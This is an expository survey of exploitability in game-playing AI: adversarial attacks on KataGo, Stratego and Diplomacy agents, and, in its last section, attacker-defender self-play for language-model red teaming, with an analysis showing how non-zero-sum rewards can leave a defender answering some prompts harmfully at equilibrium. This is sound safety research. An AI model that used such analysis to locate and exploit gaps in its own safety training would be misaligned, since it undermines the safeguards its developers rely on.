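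An adversary's average winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where researchers could compare this bound with the true figure, neural-network adversaries reached between 86 and 97 per cent of it. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, they reached 99 per cent against a policy that acts at random but only 69 per cent against one that always calls. An older method, local best response, combines a shallow search with the assumption that the opponent will keep calling. It reached 99 per cent against the policy that always calls but only 65 per cent against the random one.

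The researchers also attacked their own versions of AlphaZero. In chess, the adversary beat a version trained on 50,000 batches of data but not versions trained on 100,000 or more. The later versions were still beatable, since even the full program could not defeat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5. The adversary failed because it started with a random network and never won a game against the later versions, which left it no wins to learn from, so its failure is not evidence that the chess program was safe.

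In Go, the adversary succeeded however much AlphaZero searched, though more search made the exploit slower to find. The exploit relied on a technicality in scoring, which is that human players remove hopeless stones before they count the score but most Go software does not. The adversary steered AlphaZero into ending games when it wrongly expected to win under the software's rules. The final version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary won 90 per cent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent against AlphaZero with a moderate amount of search.

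Learning an adversary takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, an exact best response takes 30 microseconds to compute, while a learned one takes 150 seconds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation and no training. It looks for situations in which a policy plays badly.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and it learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against it as follows:

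1. Freeze KataGo. The adversary may query KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights.
2. Play games between the two, and train the adversary only on its own moves.
3. In the adversary's search, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. When the adversary wins often enough, move to a later version, and eventually let KataGo search more.

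The first adversary trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute that KataGo had used, and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a second adversary.

The second adversary beats KataGo on the board by luring it into forming a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (roughly the number of positions it examines before each move), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end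 consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but notable for a player that amateurs can beat. People can use the strategy more effectively. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

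### Beating everyone and remaining exploitable

A program's strength is an average over the opponents it meets, while its exploitability depends on the possible opponent that would do best against it. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary's 97.3 per cent win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least about 0.95, if the adversary took each colour equally often. A program that resigns every game has an exploitability of 1, so by this measure KataGo, one of the strongest Go players in the world, was only slightly better.

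The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. If these were the only strategies in Go, the game would be almost the same as rock-paper-scissors, and players at equilibrium would use each about a third of the time. But in the full game, both players see the whole board, so perfect play doesn't require randomising. A program that played like KataGo but handled rings of stones correctly would be at least KataGo's equal and would beat the other two.

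Self-play does little to turn KataGo into that program. Each update improves its results against a copy of itself, and a copy doesn't play the weak moves that lead to these rings. The positions rarely come up in training, so KataGo's misjudgement of them goes uncorrected. Schmid's example of players who neglect positions that their current opponent avoids has the same cause.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues that real games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, so cycles should be rare among strong programs. The adversary shows a limit of this argument, because exploitability is measured against every possible opponent, including those who would lose to nearly everyone else.

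### Defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied this defence over a longer period and added two of their own:

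- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** They trained an adversary against KataGo, then trained KataGo partly against that adversary, and repeated this for nine rounds.
- **A different network.** They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table also includes the earlier results of Wang and colleagues and a figure from *Beyond the Board*, in which the research organisation FAR.AI summarises the defence study.

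| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| | New attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
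| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is superhuman at about 64 visits, so every row describes a program stronger than any human, except the row for the vision transformer, which Tseng and colleagues put at the level of top humans. In the attack without rings, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

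The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. After nine rounds, the new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, and further training did not help it. But each defence worked much better against attacks KataGo had trained on than against new ones. The nine-round program lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries from earlier rounds, yet small changes to the stones inside the ring were enough to defeat it again. People find the new versions of the attack no harder to defend against than the old ones.

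The nine rounds resemble double oracle, but the responses are only approximate. Go also has so many strategies that double oracle's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium has little practical value. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them, which limited the number of rounds.

The vision transformer failed too, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest that PSRO or the method behind DeepNash might discover ring attacks during training and remove the weakness, but they did not test this. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence that self-play isn't the whole explanation. They trained two Go networks on a million human games and tested them on 24 games recorded from the original adversary. The estimated probability of a successful attack was 70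 per cent for a convolutional network and 24 per cent for a hybrid that includes transformer layers. Neither network had learned from self-play, so the weakness may come from any training data in which large rings seldom matter. The hybrid's result is encouraging, but Ju and colleagues measured it on old games, and in the earlier studies new adversaries defeated programs that had learned to withstand old ones.

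In July 2026, the professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in a three-game match, losing the first game and winning the next two (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). In the second game he chose an opening that filled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. His plan was to protect a lead, so the match shows how far ahead of the best humans KataGo is in ordinary play but is weak evidence about its exploitability.

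### DeepNash and Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players must randomise to keep their arrangements hard to guess, so a method that tends towards equilibrium should have a greater advantage than in Go. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, designed DeepNash to approximate an equilibrium. They decided against minimising exploitability directly because estimating a best response during training would be intractable. They chose regularised Nash dynamics instead because a Lyapunov function guarantees that each stage of its idealised version converges.

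Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash converges to an approximate equilibrium and is robust against opponents who try to exploit it. The theory does not establish this for the program that played, which uses a neural network and sampled games, and after training filters out unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. The evidence from play consists of win rates. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon, placing third in the rankings, and more than 97 per cent of its games against older Stratego programs.

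In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) question how much the Gravon results show. Most strong players had left the site by then. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses or try the same trick twice. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

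Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos with less than $8,000 of computing; they estimate that DeepNash's computing cost at least $3 million. Ataraxos trains against itself using policy gradients, with a penalty that pulls its moves towards random play. The penalty and the size of the updates both shrink during training. When the researchers weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, but its play became predictable and often easy to exploit.

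Before each move, Ataraxos guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, simulates how the game might continue, and makes one more regularised update to its policy for that decision. Here too a penalty keeps the new policy close to the trained one. Without the penalty, search lowered the program's rating from 2095 to 1733, because the program adapted too closely to the way its own network plays. With the penalty, search raised the rating to 2218.

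The main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to study it between games, and earned $100 for every win and $50 for every draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It also beat Niemeijer in a 50-game series of Barrage, a version with eight pieces per player, winning 31 games, losing 14 and drawing 5. Before that series, he had already played 50 games against the same program without search.

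These conditions make the series a much better test of exploitability than the games on Gravon, although Sokota and colleagues still report a win rate. Niemeijer was in effect searching for a best response, and he had expert knowledge but only a few dozen hours of play in which to find one.

### Generals.io

DeepNash and Ataraxos both use regularisation methods from equilibrium research. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested a simpler method in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In Generals.io, two players expand their territory across a grid and try to capture each other's base, and each sees only the area around their own cells. The researchers used PPO to train an agent only against its current self, with a reward based solely on winning or losing. They used no human games, but added a bonus for randomness. Early in training, they placed the bases close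 together so that games would produce a winner.

After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent played on the public ladder for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games. Over a slightly longer period, it beat the two strongest human players 189 to 67 and 32 to 18.

The agent that played used a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training iterations, rather than the latest weights. In head-to-head games, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint after the early stage of training. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network retains the ability to handle opponents that the current network no longer faces.

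### What a won match shows about exploitability

If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and each player started equally often, the matches give the following estimated lower bounds on exploitability.

| Program | Opponent | Program's wins, draws, losses | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 4,096 visits | Learned adversary | 27, 0, 973 | 0.95 |
| DeepNash | Players at the 2023 championship | 19, 0, 9 | −0.36 |
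| Ataraxos | Niemeijer | 15, 4, 1 | −0.70 |
| Generals.io agent | Strongest human | 189, 0, 67 | −0.48 |
| Generals.io agent | Second-strongest human | 32, 0, 18 | −0.28 |

Exploitability is never negative, so the last four rows put no useful bound on it. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent could be close to equilibrium, or they could have an undiscovered weakness as serious as KataGo's. Their losses don't show which is true, because even an equilibrium strategy loses individual games when luck and hidden information play a part.

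A skilled opponent's failure to find a weakness seems to be only weak evidence that none exists, judging by KataGo's history. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before their adversary found it. That adversary trained for about 2,200 GPU-days, far more practice than Niemeijer could get in 20 games.

### Two standards for a large game

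One view is that equilibrium remains the right standard, and that these systems either fall short of it or haven't faced a serious test. All three games are two-player and zero-sum, so the minimax guarantee applies, and designers have good reason to want it. KataGo also shows that a high win rate can be a poor substitute, because its win rate reflected only the opponents it had met so far. Once the attack was public, people could learn it and use it against other programs.

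The other view is that strength against actual opponents is the practical standard. Teams already report their results this way, and policy-gradient training with winning as its only objective has produced some of the world's best players. Exploitability also hardly distinguishes KataGo from a program that always resigns, although KataGo is far more useful to someone who wants to analyse a game or practise against a strong opponent.

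The better standard depends on whether opponents can study the program. Match results are a reasonable guide for a training partner, since its users gain nothing from tricking it, but not for a fixed policy whose opponents have the time and motive to look for weaknesses. The policy's worst-case performance then matters, even if nobody can measure it exactly.

Researchers can at least measure how much training an adversary needs to beat a program. *Approximate exploitability* proposes judging policies this way, and Tseng and colleagues make it one of their definitions of robustness. This measure distinguishes a strong program from one that resigns, and it can show partial progress, such as the increase in training needed to attack KataGo after nine rounds of defence. The result is an upper estimate, since a better attack may need less training. Sokota and colleagues have published their Stratego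 code, so other researchers could run this test on Ataraxos. An adversary that won consistently would reveal a weakness that Niemeijer missed, while one that failed would show only that its particular method and amount of training were not enough.

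## Diplomacy: when equilibria are many

The minimax guarantee gives the designers of Go and Stratego programs a reason to aim for an equilibrium, but it doesn't extend to games with more than two players or to two-player games in which the players' interests partly coincide. In such games, a player can follow an equilibrium strategy and still do badly if the other players are following a different equilibrium.

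### Two small games

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This game has three equilibria, which fill the first three rows of the table:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to each | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 1 |

All three equilibria have zero exploitability, although tossing coins gives only half the expected payoff. Minimizing exploitability also doesn't help players who prepare separately to choose the same equilibrium, so they may end up in the last row. Interchangeability rules out this risk in two-player zero-sum games. Game theorists call the problem of settling on one equilibrium "equilibrium selection".

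Self-play selects an equilibrium by chance. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A learner trains against a copy of itself and chooses left with probability p. Left then scores p on average and right scores 1 − p, so training pushes p towards 1 if it starts above ½ and towards 0 if it starts below. Either way, the learner ends up with a perfect score against its copy. But two learners trained from separate random starts choose the same side only half of the time, so they average 0.5 against each other. With k options, they would average 1/k.

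The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so the players don't have to choose among equilibria. But both would earn more by cooperating (4 each instead of 3, in the version used earlier). Exploitability doesn't reflect this loss because it measures only what a player could gain by changing strategy alone.

Repeating the game makes cooperation possible, but not for every kind of learner. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Over 100 rounds against this player, constant cooperation earns 400 and constant defection earns 302 (5 in the first round and 3 in each of the others). Regret, however, is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed. If both players cooperated in all 100 rounds, defecting against those same moves would have earned 500. Each player's regret is therefore 100, and a regret-minimising learner shifts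 towards defection. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, use this example to show that regret doesn't account for how a player's moves teach the opponent to respond. The infinitely repeated dilemma has equilibria in which both players cooperate. But it has infinitely many equilibria (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021, *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*), so the problem of selecting one remains.

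### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another unit's attack, including one by a different player, and players usually need temporary alliances to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they can coordinate only through their moves. The game is zero-sum, but two players can still gain together at the expense of the rest.

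Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play alone. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so DORA works with a short list. At each position it visits, it does the following:

1. A policy network proposes a few candidate actions for each player.
2. Regret matching approximates an equilibrium of a one-turn game limited to these actions. The payoffs come from a value network, which estimates how well each player will do from the resulting position.
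3. A double oracle step alters the orders of a few neighbouring units in the listed actions, and adds an altered action if it does better against the current equilibrium.
4. The players act on the equilibrium, with occasional random choices. The value network learns to predict the equilibrium's payoffs, and the policy network learns to propose its actions.

Here the equilibrium is part of the update, which is unusual among the methods described so far. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact version, which uses tables instead of networks, converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They have no such proof for seven players, and no one has supplied one since. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) reports that no general guarantee exists for regret-minimising self-play in the multi-player games it studies, which concern language models and human preferences.

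In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA scored 87 per cent over 26 games against top human players of the variant, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. The humans could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. But an opponent trained against the frozen program won 90.5 per cent of its games. On the scale used for KataGo, DORA's exploitability was therefore at least 0.81, assuming the opponent played both sides equally often. Like KataGo, DORA was stronger than the best humans but still far from equilibrium.

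In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another, so an equal share of the score is one seventh, or 14.3 per cent. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-start agent" began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
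| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-start agent | 0.5% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

### Did DORA reach a different equilibrium?

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that through self-play DORA reached an equilibrium incompatible with human play. A supporting order has no effect unless it exactly matches the move it supports, so two players who want to attack a third have to agree on who attacks, who supports and where. Several arrangements may work equally well, but a newcomer who expects a different one from the other players gets no support.

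The results fit this account better than a simple difference in strength. If DORA were weaker, a lone SearchBot should do well among six DORAs, and if DORA were stronger, a lone DORA should do well among six SearchBots, but neither did. The two DORA runs are better evidence because they used the same method and were presumably about equally strong, yet a lone agent from either run did badly among six from the other.

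A failure to coordinate probably accounts for much of the difference between DORA's two-player and seven-player results, because only the seven-player game requires partners. The networks may also misjudge positions they rarely saw in training, as KataGo does with rings of stones. However, human opponents must have led DORA into unfamiliar positions in the two-player variant too, and it still beat them.

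Showing that these different conventions are equilibria is harder, because six copies of the same program can coordinate whether or not each is playing a best response. The direct test would be to freeze six copies and train a seventh player against them. SearchBot's score of 1.1 per cent shows only that one deviation fails. A trained opponent found large weaknesses in the agent for the two-player game, where the theory is much more favourable, so it would be surprising if the seven-player agent were at an equilibrium.

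### Keeping self-play close to human play

The human-start agent did well against SearchBot, but starting from human play was not enough by itself. In the best version, the human-trained network that proposed actions during training games stayed fixed, and the designers stopped training early.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more systematic remedy called piKL. It uses the same kind of KL penalty that damps cycling in poker, with strength λ, but the reference policy imitates humans. The bias that the penalty causes is unwanted in poker but intended in Diplomacy, where it keeps play close to human conventions.

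The two settings also differ in how much the choice of equilibrium matters. In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) used the reference policy to choose among the equilibria of small two-player zero-sum games. The resulting strategies all had the same payoff against a best response, to within 0.0001, so the choice mattered only against opponents who were not playing an equilibrium strategy.

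Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built piKL into self-play to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. When planning, Diplodocus assumes that the other players' λ, which sets how closely they follow human habits, ranges from 0.0001 to 0.1. It chooses its own move with λ at 0.0001, so it expects fairly human behaviour from others but is freer to depart from it.

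The agents played against a mixed population of programs and in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one program and six humans. BRBot is an approximate best response to a policy that imitates humans.

| Agent | Score among programs | Score among humans | Tournament rank out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
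| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are about 1 percentage point among programs and 3 to 4 among humans, so the tournament alone doesn't show whether Diplodocus is stronger than BRBot or the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. DORA's 13 per cent is close to an equal share and much higher than its score against its own second run. Some of the humans were beginners, and people may also adapt to an unusual neighbour, which frozen programs cannot do.

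During training, unregularised agents drifted steadily away from human play, even when they started from it, while Diplodocus-High became stronger and still predicted human moves well. Its self-play approximates an equilibrium of a modified game that adds a penalty for unusual behaviour, but the move it finally chooses is closer to a best response to a model of its opponents.

Meta's Cicero, introduced the same year, plays the full game with negotiation. Its reference policy depends on the conversation so far, so an offer of support changes what Cicero expects the other player to do. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero's average score over 40 online games was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, who had not been told that a program was playing. General-purpose language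 models can now play the full game without Diplomacy training, according to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), though 6 to 14 per cent of their orders contained errors.

### Six-player poker

Self-play can succeed in games with more than two players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) computed the basic strategy of their program Pluribus with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, without human data, for about $144 of cloud computing. Pluribus improves on that strategy during play by searching ahead.

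The method keeps average regret low in any finite game, but with six players this doesn't imply that the average strategies approach an equilibrium. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) cites three-player experiments in which the method came close to an equilibrium in Kuhn poker but not in Leduc poker. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats human professionals, and they doubted that an equilibrium would be the right target even if they could compute one.

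Pluribus was tested in two formats of 10,000 hands each. Playing alone against five professionals, it won 48 ± 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When one professional faced five copies of Pluribus, the copies won 32 ± 15 thousandths per hand. The second format has some bearing on equilibrium, because the professional is in effect looking for a profitable deviation from a table of six Pluribus players. Neither of the two professionals who tried found one in 5,000 hands each. That is reassuring, but one may still exist, since KataGo's ring weakness went unnoticed for longer.

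DORA and Pluribus have similar theoretical backing, so the difference in their results probably comes from the games. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in the Cicero paper that self-play may suffice in poker because it offers few chances to cooperate. A poker strategy can be strong without matching anyone else's, but in Diplomacy an order to support another player's unit works only if it matches that player's order.

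### Teams

In a game between two teams, as in a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. But if each team member learns separately, training can stop at a point where no member can improve alone but the team could improve if its members changed together. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Fictitious Cross-Play*, call this a local Nash equilibrium. (In gradient play, the term instead means that no player can gain by making a small change to its parameters.) At a global equilibrium, no team can gain even if its members change together.

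Their example is rock-paper-scissors for teams of two. Each member chooses 0 or 1, and the team plays rock if both choose 0, scissors if both choose 1, and paper if they differ. (The paper's statement of the rules swaps paper and scissors, but its analysis requires this version.) Suppose everyone chooses 1, so both teams play scissors. If one member switches alone, their team plays paper and loses. If both members of a team switch, it plays rock and wins. Exploitability is therefore 0 if only individuals can deviate, and 1 if whole teams can. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, both ordinary and fictitious self-play settled on scissors.

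They also prove that this can happen to a broad class of methods, including fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation. In a game they constructed for teams of N players, the probability that such a method misses the global equilibrium from a random start approaches 1 exponentially fast as N grows.

PSRO avoids the trap if its oracle trains a whole team against fixed opponents, but it has to train each new team from scratch. Fictitious Cross-Play keeps one main policy and trains it against itself, its past versions and a second population of policies. The policies in that population train as teams to beat frozen versions of the main policy, so they can find joint changes that individuals miss. In a three-against-three battle game, trained opponents gained about half as much against Fictitious Cross-Play's policies as against the next-best method's. In simulated eleven-a-side football,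 Fictitious Cross-Play won over 94 per cent of its matches against two existing programs.

### Correlated equilibrium

In team rock-paper-scissors, the two members of a team also need a shared random signal to reach the global equilibrium. They could, for example, draw one joint policy for the whole team. At the equilibrium, each team plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time. If the members choose 1 independently with probabilities p and q, they need pq = ⅓ for scissors and (1 − p)(1 − q) = ⅓ for rock. Together these give p + q = 1, but then pq is at most ¼.

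The definition of a correlated equilibrium includes such a signal. A device draws a combination of actions and privately recommends to each player its own action. The players are at a correlated equilibrium if none can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Traffic lights work this way. In the left-or-right game, each player earns 1 if a shared coin sends both left or both right, compared with 0.5 on average if they toss separate coins.

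Correlated equilibria also suit learning better than Nash equilibria do. Shoham and colleagues note in their 2006 essay that under Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's 2000 version of regret matching, the joint record of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria. Hedge, another regret-minimising method, generally reaches a weaker version called a coarse correlated equilibrium, according to Jacob and colleagues. Here, no player can gain by ignoring the device and always taking one fixed action. Fictitious play in Shapley's game also comes close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, because average regret there is practically zero.

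But correlated equilibrium doesn't solve the selection problem. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated one, so there are at least as many to choose from. It also doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting. The signal also has to be available when the game is played, and Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, see no reason to assume it will be. Players who train together can use their shared history as a signal, but two DORA runs have no history in common. Cicero has a partial substitute, since its self-play uses a joint reference policy that preserves correlations between human players' moves, and it can negotiate in real games.

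### What problem is the equilibrium meant to solve?

In a 2003 survey, Shoham and colleagues criticised Nash-Q, an algorithm that updates its estimates of future payoffs by computing an equilibrium at each position. They argued that when there are several equilibria, the players would need an outside authority to coordinate their choice, and that if they had one, it was unclear why they should learn to coordinate at all. They made an exception for the minimax strategy in zero-sum games, because it determines what a player should do. DORA's update is adapted from Nash-Q, and its results eighteen years later look much like the problem they described.

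In the 2006 essay, they broadened the criticism to the whole field of multi-agent learning. Researchers would propose a learning rule and then check whether it converged to an equilibrium, without saying what problem convergence would solve. Shoham and colleagues distinguished five aims that could justify such work:

| Aim | Question | Place of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | How can one compute a property of a game? | Often the thing to compute |
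| Descriptive | How do people or other natural agents learn? | A prediction to check against behaviour |
| Normative | Which learning rules are best responses to one another? | Applies to the rules themselves |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should agents under one designer's control learn? | Rarely needed |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent learn to earn a high reward? | Not a goal in itself |

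The limit hold'em solution belongs in the first row, and Pluribus and Diplodocus belong in the last. DORA is harder to place because its method computes equilibria, but its designers also judged it by how well it played with strangers.

Peter Stone replied to Shoham and colleagues in 2007 that multi-agent learning covers more than game theory can usefully describe, and that the value of such learning in complex settings was still an open question. They had acknowledged that equilibria can be instructive in simple games that players repeat many times, and that approximate equilibria had helped in poker.

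For the last aim, DiGiovanni and Zell describe three requirements from Powers and Shoham. A learner should earn nearly as much as a best response against a chosen class of opponents, earn at least its guaranteed minimum against anyone else, and do well against copies of itself. DiGiovanni and Zell think the third should be demanding, because many people may use the same algorithm. They want copies to reach outcomes that can't be improved for everyone at once, which rules out mutual defection. They also discuss a stricter standard, under which no user could gain by switching to another learning algorithm.

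In seven-player Diplomacy, DORA meets the third requirement only in that its copies work well together. It fails the first requirement if the chosen class of opponents is people or programs that play like them, and Diplodocus does much better on that requirement. Neither program's guaranteed minimum is known, and that minimum may be close to zero for any strategy because six opponents could ally against one player.

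## Attacker and defender language models

A guaranteed minimum would be especially valuable for a language model that anyone can use. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to comply anyway. One response is red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses before others do. Several research groups have turned red teaming into self-play between an attacker, which writes prompts, and a defender, which answers them. Some cite Nash equilibrium as a reason to expect the defender to be safe.

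### The safety theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless seed prompt and rewrites it, and the defender answers the rewritten prompt. A separate judge model decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses whatever the defender earns.

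Theorem 1 concerns an idealised version of this game. The defender receives a score between −1 and 1, and the attacker receives the opposite. A harmful answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and no safe answer scores less than 0. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof is short:

1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0. At equilibrium it cannot gain by switching to this strategy, so its average score is already at least 0.
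2. Suppose some prompt draws an answer with a negative expected score. The attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender's average below 0.
3. The attacker would gain from this switch, so the players were not at an equilibrium.

The same argument works for players who are only near an equilibrium. If the defender could gain at most p by switching strategies and the attacker at most q, the defender's average score is at least −p, and no prompt has an expected score below −(p + q), where p + q is the duality gap. A gap of 0.01 would guarantee an expected score of at least −0.01 on every prompt, so a reliable measurement of low exploitability would be strong evidence of safety.

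A single prompt that always draws a harmful answer scores −1, so the gap is at least 1 and exploitability is at least ½. Against the same attacker, a defender with one such weakness is exactly as exploitable as one that complies with every harmful request. Exploitability has the same drawback in Go, where it is nearly the same for KataGo and a program that resigns.

### Rewards that are not zero-sum

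The proof relies on the attacker having nothing to gain except a lower score for the defender. Suppose the attacker can send prompt A or prompt B, and the designers add a bonus of 2 for sending A, perhaps because it is more fluent:

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal | 0 | 2 |
| A | Harmful | −1 | 3 |
| B | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| B | Harmful | −1 | 1 |

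If a defender refuses A but answers B harmfully, and the attacker earns 2 from A but would earn only 1 from B, the attacker keeps sending A. The defender already gives the best answer to A, and its answer to B doesn't affect its payoff because the attacker never sends B. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though the defender would answer B harmfully. Without the bonus, the attacker would switch to B, but the theorem fails for any bonus of at least 1.

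Self-RedTeam also adds shaping rewards to encourage desired behavior. Both players earn a reward for separating their private reasoning from their answer in the required format. The attacker earns another if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label, harmful or harmless, as the seed. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards fall outside the zero-sum payoff. They treat them as constraints on the players' strategies, which the actual rewards approximate as penalties if they are large enough. The payoff within the constraints is still zero-sum, so they conclude that the theorem applies unchanged. They also state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one.

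The original proof doesn't quite fit the constrained game, because the defender can't refuse harmless prompts and the attacker must remain able to write them. This rules out a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that always sends one harmful prompt. The proof is easy to repair by having the defender refuse only harmful prompts and the attacker send the damaging prompt only for seeds with the same label. The attacker then receives both shaping rewards in full, so unlike the bonus on A, they don't discourage it from switching.

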